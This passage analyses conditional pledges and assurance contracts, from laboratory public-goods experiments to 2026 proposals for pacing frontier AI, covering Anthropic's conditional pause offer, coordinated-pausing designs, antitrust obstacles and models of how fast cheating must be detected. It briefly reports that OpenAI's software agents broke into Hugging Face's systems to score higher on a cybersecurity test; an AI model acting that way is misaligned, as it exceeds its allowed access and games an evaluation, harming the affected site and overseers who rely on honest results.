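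Reischmann (2015) tested this in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* with 195 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each had 10 points per round to keep or contribute, and every contribution paid each of the five members 6 points. Without conditions, a contributor loses 4 points whatever the others do.

The scheme has many equilibria in a single round, including one in which nobody contributes. Reischmann and Oechssler's theory relies instead on repeated rounds and on safe offers, which can't leave a person contributing and worse off than now. Suppose three people contribute and earn 18 points each, while the other two earn 28. Either of the two can safely offer to contribute if all five do, because he would then earn 30. The first such offer changes nothing, but once both make it, all five contribute. The process can also stop at four contributors. If each of them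 contributes on condition that at least four people do, the fifth earns 34 by staying out and only 30 by joining.

The table shows the share of people who contributed in the last ten rounds. In the second version, each person had a one in five chance of getting nothing from the project, and the figures leave out the people who got nothing.

| Version | With conditional offers | With plain contributions |
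|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains equally and knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Each person knows only his own gain | 81% | 53% |

Contributions started at similar levels with and without conditions, then declined under plain giving but held up under the conditional scheme. In the first version, every group using conditional offers had at least four contributors in each of the last four rounds. In the second version, contributions collapsed in the final rounds, dropping by more than under plain giving, because one person who withdraws can leave everyone else's condition unmet.

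The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than the offers that led to them. Of the 20 groups using conditional offers, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and in all 14 nobody could have gained without someone else losing. But only about half of the offers were safe in the theory's sense.

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extended the scheme to contributions of any size. Each person sent two offers of the form "I will give x if the total reaches y", one to protect what the group had already achieved and one to propose more. When everyone knew the others' values, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient and contributions were higher than under plain giving. When they didn't, plain giving did equally well, so the advantage of conditions in the first experiment may not be general.

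Reischmann (2015) points out in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* that the scheme needs nobody with the power to force people to take part. But in the laboratory, a computer collected every contribution the offers called for, and governments have no such collector.

### How matching compares with a threshold

Suppose the same five countries instead consider a treaty with a threshold, under which each contributes 2.5 units if all five join and nobody contributes otherwise. If all five join, each gains 2.5, the same as with matching at 0.375.

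If they don't, the treaty produces nothing, while a matching scheme with three or four members still produces 7.5 or 10 units. Matching is thus less likely to fail completely, provided that the good can be supplied in small amounts. Matched pledges of $700, for example, can't pay for an $800 dike. Matching also produces nothing if nobody announces a rate.

If one country refuses to join the treaty, each of the others loses 2.5, so that country can demand a lot for its signature. Under matching, the other four can raise their rates and lose only 1 each, so the holdout has less bargaining power. But it also has less reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying out, whereas it would get nothing by blocking the treaty if the others kept their word.

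Countries that match also need to know more about one another. An organiser who sets a threshold needs to know what the good costs and whether enough people want it. Countries choosing matching rates need to know what a unit is worth to the others. If they believed a unit was worth 0.4 to each country when it was worth 0.3, they would set the rate at 0.375 instead of the required 0.58 or so, and the scheme would produce nothing. Reischmann's conditional offers avoid this problem because they use no information about people's preferences.

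Thresholds are easier to verify than matching commitments. Someone has to count the contributions or ratifications only once, when the total reaches the target. Under matching, every contribution obliges the other countries to contribute, so they must keep measuring one another's efforts in the same units. The governments that made conditional offers at Copenhagen never agreed on such a measure. A carbon price is easier to observe than effort, although a government could charge the agreed price and quietly cut its other fuel taxes.

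When one country cuts back, a threshold tends to make the others respond too much or too little. If the threshold applies throughout, a small cut can release everyone. If it applies only at the start, as in most treaties, the other countries stay bound whatever happens. With matching, the others reduce their contributions in proportion to the cut. Suppose all five countries match each other's basic contributions at a rate of 0.5, and one cuts its basic contribution from 1 to 0.9. The other four each contribute 0.05 less in matches, and the total falls from 15 to 14.7. The country that cut back saves 0.1 but loses 0.12 in benefits, so it has no reason to cut.

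A cut in a country's matching rate is more dangerous, because at a rate of 0.375 even a small cut by one country makes basic contributions unprofitable for the rest. Matching can also decline gradually if countries respond to each other's latest efforts rather than to a fixed agreement. If two countries each do 95 per cent of what the other did the year before, after ten years both will be doing 60 per cent of what they did originally.

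## Conditional offers to slow frontier AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is one of a few companies developing the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. In June 2026 it said it expected to slow down if its competitors did, an offer much like those governments had made at Copenhagen. Over the next six months, executives, employees and politicians made their own proposals, most of them under the name "pacing".

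A true conditional pledge specifies what the pledger will do, whose choices that depends on, how many of them are needed, and who decides whether the condition has been met. The table shows which of these details each of the main statements includes.

| Statement | Condition | Whose choices count | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to human-level AI first | Any such rival | OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
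| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Safeguards fall short while Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic and its nearest rivals | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | Verification systems exist, and others verifiably slow or stop | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Nobody named | Anthropic expects to slow down or pause for a time |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None | – | – | Governments should help build ways to control the pace |
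| State legislators' call, September 2026 | None | All frontier developers | Independent third parties | Developers should negotiate a pacing agreement |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | None for the part Anthropic has promised | Anthropic, later also OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Evaluators work inside the company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Six companies | An external auditor | Companies adopt internal controls |
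| Anthropic's trial, November 2026 | None | Anthropic | Anthropic | New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research |

Only the June offer depends on other developers' restraint, and it leaves out the number of developers and the judge.

### Two promises with a private judge

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the commitment.

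This promise is conditional on a rival's success rather than on the rival's restraint. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. It has never announced that a rival qualified, and in June 2026 Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as fierce competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would hurt the company most in such a close race.

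### The offer of June 2026

The fullest conditional offer came in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, might make progress too fast for people to control. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. If developers could verify that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did the same.

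The offer has two conditions. Somebody must first build the verification systems, and the other developers must then act. Even if both conditions are met, Anthropic has said what it expects to do but has not committed to it.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that the requirements for a meaningful pause had not been met. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and the pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They thought verification would be harder than in arms control, because a company can hide a training run, the long computation that produces a model, more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. A developer that continued in secret might take the lead. They said one company could pause alone immediately, but this would mostly change who was in front.

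If a second company published the same offer, both could continue at full speed without breaking their promises, since each would be waiting for the other to stop. Reischmann and Oechssler's scheme could turn two such offers into a pause, but only if the conditions were numerical.

### Letters and endorsements

In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents, which can act on their own for hours, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

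Employees of the main AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog, the signatories urged governments to help develop the technical and institutional means of keeping AI under human oversight, but did not advocate a halt. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. Nobody promised to do anything by signing, so the 1,134 names show support but do not count towards a threshold.

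On 3 September, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to work together until safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. They left the number of participants, the trigger and any penalty to the companies. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, stresses that the agreement would not replace government action. The legislators said they turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

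Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed first that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

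Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, one part of the plan, is unconditional. Amodei expected some coordination between companies to need government support because of legal obstacles. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow by a given amount if a given number of rivals did. The plan is therefore less of a conditional pledge than the June offer, although it received far more support.

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities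 from the public. This would differ from the restraint Anthropic described in June, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

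On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies' commitments do not depend on one another and do not include slowing down.

### What Anthropic did in November

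In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Here too, the company making the promise judges whether its condition has been met.

He also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a government power to block dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

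In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate what these steps would achieve. The first row of the table assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement in a model. The second row assumes that the 14-day wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
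|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thought this slightly too low. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of events that have not happened. But they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains, which matters to anyone trying to match another company's restraint.

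### A pause that starts with a failed test

The most detailed design for a pause is older than any of these offers. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons. The scheme then works as follows:

1. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
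2. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
3. All of them restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, often with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause.

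They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to judge.

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
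| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer a legal requirement in the long run and think the mutual auditor is the most promising version until then. In that version, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor and agrees to pause whenever any participant's model fails. A pausing agreement is weaker because a developer could keep working and pay the penalty.

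The word "threshold" has a different meaning in this scheme than in an assurance contract. One model failing a test triggers the pause, however many developers have joined. The scheme starts with whoever signs, but Alaga and Schuett expect that developers will be willing to join only if their main competitors do. An assurance contract addresses this problem, and the auditor could use one by making every contract take effect only once, say, the five leading developers have signed.

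"Similar" and "dangerous" also need definitions, which Alaga and Schuett leave to later research. If a test finds dangerous hacking skills in one company's model, a competitor will have a strong incentive to argue that its own model is different.

### A walkout by researchers

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers, rather than companies, would pledge to stop working on more capable models for at least K months once N people at each frontier laboratory had made the same pledge. The proposal leaves K and N open, and its author suggested first surveying researchers to find out what terms they would accept. The author was looking for someone else to run the project.

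The laboratories would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory, with the names hidden, so that signers could see how close the pledges were to the trigger. Signers could keep their pledge by taking a holiday, going on unpaid leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. Anyone who changed jobs would withdraw their pledge.

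This is an assurance contract, and the organiser checks the condition by counting signers. Separate thresholds at each laboratory protect signers from weakening their own employer while its rivals carry on, but the contract fails if any one laboratory falls short. If each of the seven laboratories had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 21 per cent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33 per cent, but might make Western researchers less willing to walk out.

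The companies just behind the leader would also be hard to leave out. In May 2026 the leading model scored 160 on the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while Meta's best model scored 155 and xAI's 154. The top score was rising by about 13.6 points a year. At that rate Meta and xAI were four or five months behind, so a year-long pause without them would let them take the lead.

The organiser would have to confirm that signers worked where they claimed, without exposing them to their employers. Signers could lose their jobs for walking out, and foreign staff on common American work visas would then have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Nothing would compel signers to leave once the pledge was triggered, so the organiser would have the same trouble as the Free State Project, where most of those who promised to move never did.

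### Entry conditions in AI treaties

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, takes effect after five ratifications, at least three from Council members. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the pace of AI development. As with the High Seas Treaty, a low threshold can work because early members give up little.

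A treaty to slow AI development would need particular countries to join. Lifland wants the United States and China to negotiate one, and the plans he cites include a 2025 draft from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposes a coalition led by those two countries. As with the test ban, negotiators would have to choose between requiring both countries to ratify before the treaty takes effect, which would give each a veto, and risking that it starts without them.

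Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before any entry clause is met, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. His plan gives up the protection of an assurance contract to make the offer more believable. How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on how long the talks last.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

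Competing companies that agree to pause could break American antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the companies' reasons, including output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce less.

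An agreement to slow AI development for safety can look like collusion to cut costs. Suppose two AI companies each release a new model every six months, spending $5 billion on each model. If they agree to release only one a year each, each company saves $5 billion a year and customers wait longer for new models. The terms of the agreement would be the same whether the companies wanted to save money or make time for safety tests.

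Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that safety would be a good defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and in 1978 the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

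Details such as notification, verification and penalties would make a pause reliable, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. The same is true of the condition in an assurance contract. A company can stop on its own without agreeing anything with its competitors, but if it stops only on the condition that they do, its decision depends on theirs.

Felstead compares three remedies:

- *Guidance.* The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. They had already opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, and Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety work. But guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.
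- *A statute.* If Congress required developers to stop at a given level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one soon. It would also bind developers who would never have pledged.
- *Separate contracts with an auditor.* No developer would sign anything with a competitor. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, imagine that individual agreements with a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead considers the arrangement easier to defend but not safe, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

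Felstead's caution seems justified. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired even though each had dealt separately with the same cinema chain. Each distributor knew that the chain had made the others the same proposal. Developers who signed identical contracts with one auditor would know much the same about one another.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver and that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows exceptions, but since 2004 companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify.

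### Who gains from a pause

Some critics think safety is a pretext. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its rivals. Fortune noted that Anthropic published its June essay a week after filing confidentially to go public, when it was valued at $965 billion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that testing rules would cost established companies little and crush new ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

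Anthropic rejects Sacks's charge. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's argument that regulation covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want to rely on regulation alone because laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Some of his other positions also fit badly with the accusation, because a company seeking legal protection would normally oppose them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

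Who would gain from a pause depends more on its terms than on anyone's motives. If every developer had to stop where it stood, the leaders would benefit by keeping their lead. If developers had to stop only above a fixed level of capability, those below it could catch up. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that a developer that was behind might do so to close the gap. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Felstead supports a legal route to a pause but would keep it narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

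## Whether a provision point fits restraint that must continue

A town that has raised the money for a bridge pays once and then has its bridge. AI developers who agree to slow down have to keep to the slower pace, and on any day each of them could gain by speeding up again. A lost lead also can't be refunded, as money for a bridge can, and nobody can say how much restraint is enough. Even one developer who stays out may undo what the others achieve.

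### Paying every day

An assurance contract settles a single decision, after which the organiser collects the money. If five developers pause on Monday, they have produced only one day's restraint, and on Tuesday each must pause again despite the same incentive not to.

A developer contributes to a pause by not doing something, so no one can collect its contribution in advance. But because developers choose repeatedly whether to hold back, each can resume work if another does, an option the bridge's donors lack. The pause therefore depends less on how many developers sign than on how quickly they would learn that one had cheated.

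### A lead that no one can refund

A donor who gets a refund is no worse off than before, but a developer who pauses for six months and then finds that a rival did not pause can't get the six months back. An assurance contract therefore protects developers only until the pause begins. After that, the time they have lost is sunk, like Ann's payments towards the path.

Six months is a long time in AI development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

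*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a developer is more likely to choose unsafe development when it is behind. In each round of the game, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it more in that round, whatever the other company does. If both companies always choose safe development, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect 68 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding an accident that wipes out its winnings. Both would therefore do better by always choosing safety if the risk of such an accident is more than 13 per cent, but each is still tempted to choose unsafe development in every round.

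*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and keeps the rule that an accident ruins only the company that has it. The real problem is probably worse, because a careless AI developer could harm everyone and would bear only part of that harm.

### An unknown target and an absent rival

An organiser can say what a bridge costs, but experts disagree about how much restraint AI needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. A pledge can require a minimum number of developers to join, but reaching that number doesn't show that their pause is long enough. In the experiments with unknown thresholds, groups facing a wide range of possible targets often contributed too little.

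Neighbours can build a dike even if some of them don't help, but a pause in AI development is closer to what economists call a weakest-link good, where the result depends on whoever contributes least. How much it matters if one developer doesn't join depends on how far behind it is and how much it learns from the leaders. If the leaders stop, their followers have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely.

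The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) with a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. In his example, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. So for a year, it makes little difference whether the follower joins. If the leader pauses alone for longer, the follower overtakes it, whereas a joint pause of two years reduces the probability to 7 per cent.

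That 7 per cent depends on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them reaches the model's most advanced level. If the follower's later development remains dangerous, the figure for the same two-year pause is 79 per cent. Such a large difference is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a forecast.

### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10 a period to each developer. One that secretly continues earns 16 a period until the others find out, L periods later. They then resume development, and in the race that follows each developer earns 4 a period. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. With later periods weighted in this way, cheating is worth an average of

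16 − 12 × δ^L

per period. Restraint holds if this is no more than 10, so δ^L must be at least one half. With δ = 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the others must find out within six periods.

This assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once it is discovered. If it keeps a lead worth R per period, δ^L must be at least 6/(16 − R).

| What the cheater earns per period after discovery | δ^L must be at least | Others must find out within |
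|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4 periods |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1 period |
| 12 | 1.50 | No speed is enough |

In the last row, a developer earns more after being caught than by keeping its word, so even instant discovery would not deter it. A lead probably also grows while it stays hidden. If the cheater's later earnings start at 4 and rise by 1 for every period it goes undetected, the limit falls from six periods to three.

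Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive a similar limit from a fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, during which a cheating firm builds an "enduring lead" equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe speed.

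An example shows how the limit works. Suppose that a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's profits by 2.7, and that a year of its rival's development cuts them by 39 per cent. Suppose also that safety research can keep up with half-speed development, and that firms value a dollar next year at 55 cents today. The formula then gives these results.

| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which restraint can last |
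|---|---|
| Below 22% | Restraint cannot last at any delay |
| 26% | 7 months |
| 33% | 2 years and 3 months |
| Above 39% | Any delay |

These firms care only about profit, so they would race even if racing carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster every year. At 26 per cent, a cheater that stayed hidden for seven months would be about three and a half months ahead at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators working inside the companies could detect cheating sooner, which supports Amodei's proposal without relying on trust in anyone's intentions.

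### A pause that becomes harder to police

The permitted delay may also shrink as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, countries keep installing computer chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

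In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from a race. If a country expects a 32 per cent chance that inspectors will catch it in time, it gains nothing on average by cheating. As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work harder to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than the countries gain from the pause.

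| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It can never hold |
| The other country needs two months to resume after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can never hold |

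Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves, and the direction of the changes is more useful. A 32 per cent chance of discovery gives little protection. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that feared an irrational rival would want far more inspection than the calculation requires.

The threat of punishment may also not be credible. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than his own simulations produce. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating by starting a race that is 80 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, so a follower that knew this could cheat without fear of punishment. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

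*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests borrowing a rule from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Negotiators would set limits that keep every developer far enough from a forbidden level of capability that others have time to react. The post says development could be frozen at the present frontier either by holding each company where it is or by letting those behind catch up with the leader. Those behind would prefer the second option, but it is harder to police. In Gan's model, no amount of inspection deters cheating between equals if any lead is enough to win.

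### What inspectors can see

Researchers have made more progress on checking known computing centres than on finding hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of how a declared group of AI chips is used, but does not cover undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the task into keeping chips inside a control system, stopping people from acquiring them outside it, and detecting hidden capacity. It argues that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable first.

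Some violations need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to notice.

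Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, and several have precedents. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An American programme for financial whistleblowers offers them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has yet done so. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the guess speculative. The guess might be too hopeful if AI systems take over the research, because software is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

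The detection lag therefore differs between activities. A known company would struggle to hide a very large training run for long from evaluators in its offices. A small team working on better algorithms might never be found. A pledge to limit large training runs fits the model better than a pledge to stop all research, but it would not limit progress from better algorithms.

### Whether the pledge is still worth making

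A conditional pledge can still get firms to start restraint together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the risk is moderate, so firms may race although both would prefer not to. Slowing down first doesn't help. In one example, a leading firm gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. A pledge that makes both firms start together avoids that loss. When the risk is low, though, no form of permanent joint restraint is an equilibrium, and a pledge would fail soon after it took effect.

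A pledge could also reveal a willingness to slow down that companies and their staff now have reason to hide. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The conditional walkout proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would show how many employees would stop work if others did too.

Critics answer that such promises are easy to make. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, describes Anthropic's June offer as only a vague willingness to take part and notes that the company released two new models five days later.

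Sinofsky's remark ignores why the offer was conditional, but the broader criticism has merit. Suppose a pause would cost a company 50 and the company sees a 1 per cent chance that the condition will be met. The expected cost of the promise is 0.5, which favourable publicity could easily outweigh. If several companies reason this way, more will pledge to stop than would actually do so. Taking a costly step now, such as admitting evaluators or helping to build inspection systems, is better evidence that a company means it.

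A condition also gives a veto to whoever must meet it. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. If China answered the same way, both would continue. As with the test ban treaty, the states whose restraint matters most could easily block the agreement.

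ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without waiting for China, because slowing down would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, making every step conditional on China would delay restraint that the United States could undertake alone. Lifland objects that the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks are necessary. Both could be right, because a long slowdown needs an agreement but a short one may not.

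### Changing the pledge to suit

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example, by a single company, of restraint with a short, renewable term. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend it in January if he isn't satisfied with progress on security.

A joint pause could use six-month terms, and development would resume unless everyone renewed. By Gan's figures, a follower that began cheating at the start of one of the first four terms could not catch the leader before the term ended. In the fifth term it could, because catching up would take only 5.7 months. This protection depends on an inspection before each renewal, because a leader that renewed without noticing the cheating would give the follower another six months.

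Renewal also gives the pause more chances to collapse. In the earlier illustration, a 5 per cent chance in each period that the pause ends in a race for some unrelated reason reduces δ from 0.9 to 0.855, so the others must discover cheating within four periods instead of six. A final term with a known end would be worse, because nobody could punish cheating in its last weeks.

Developers could set thresholds in stages, beginning with a small commitment that needs few members. Three companies might agree to wait 14 days before using new models for research, six might later agree to wait 60 days, and a pause might begin only once both the United States and China had joined. A holdout could block one stage without blocking the others, much as each streetlight has its own target in Bagnoli and Lipman's rounds of collection. The companies would also learn whether their partners keep small promises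 before relying on large ones.

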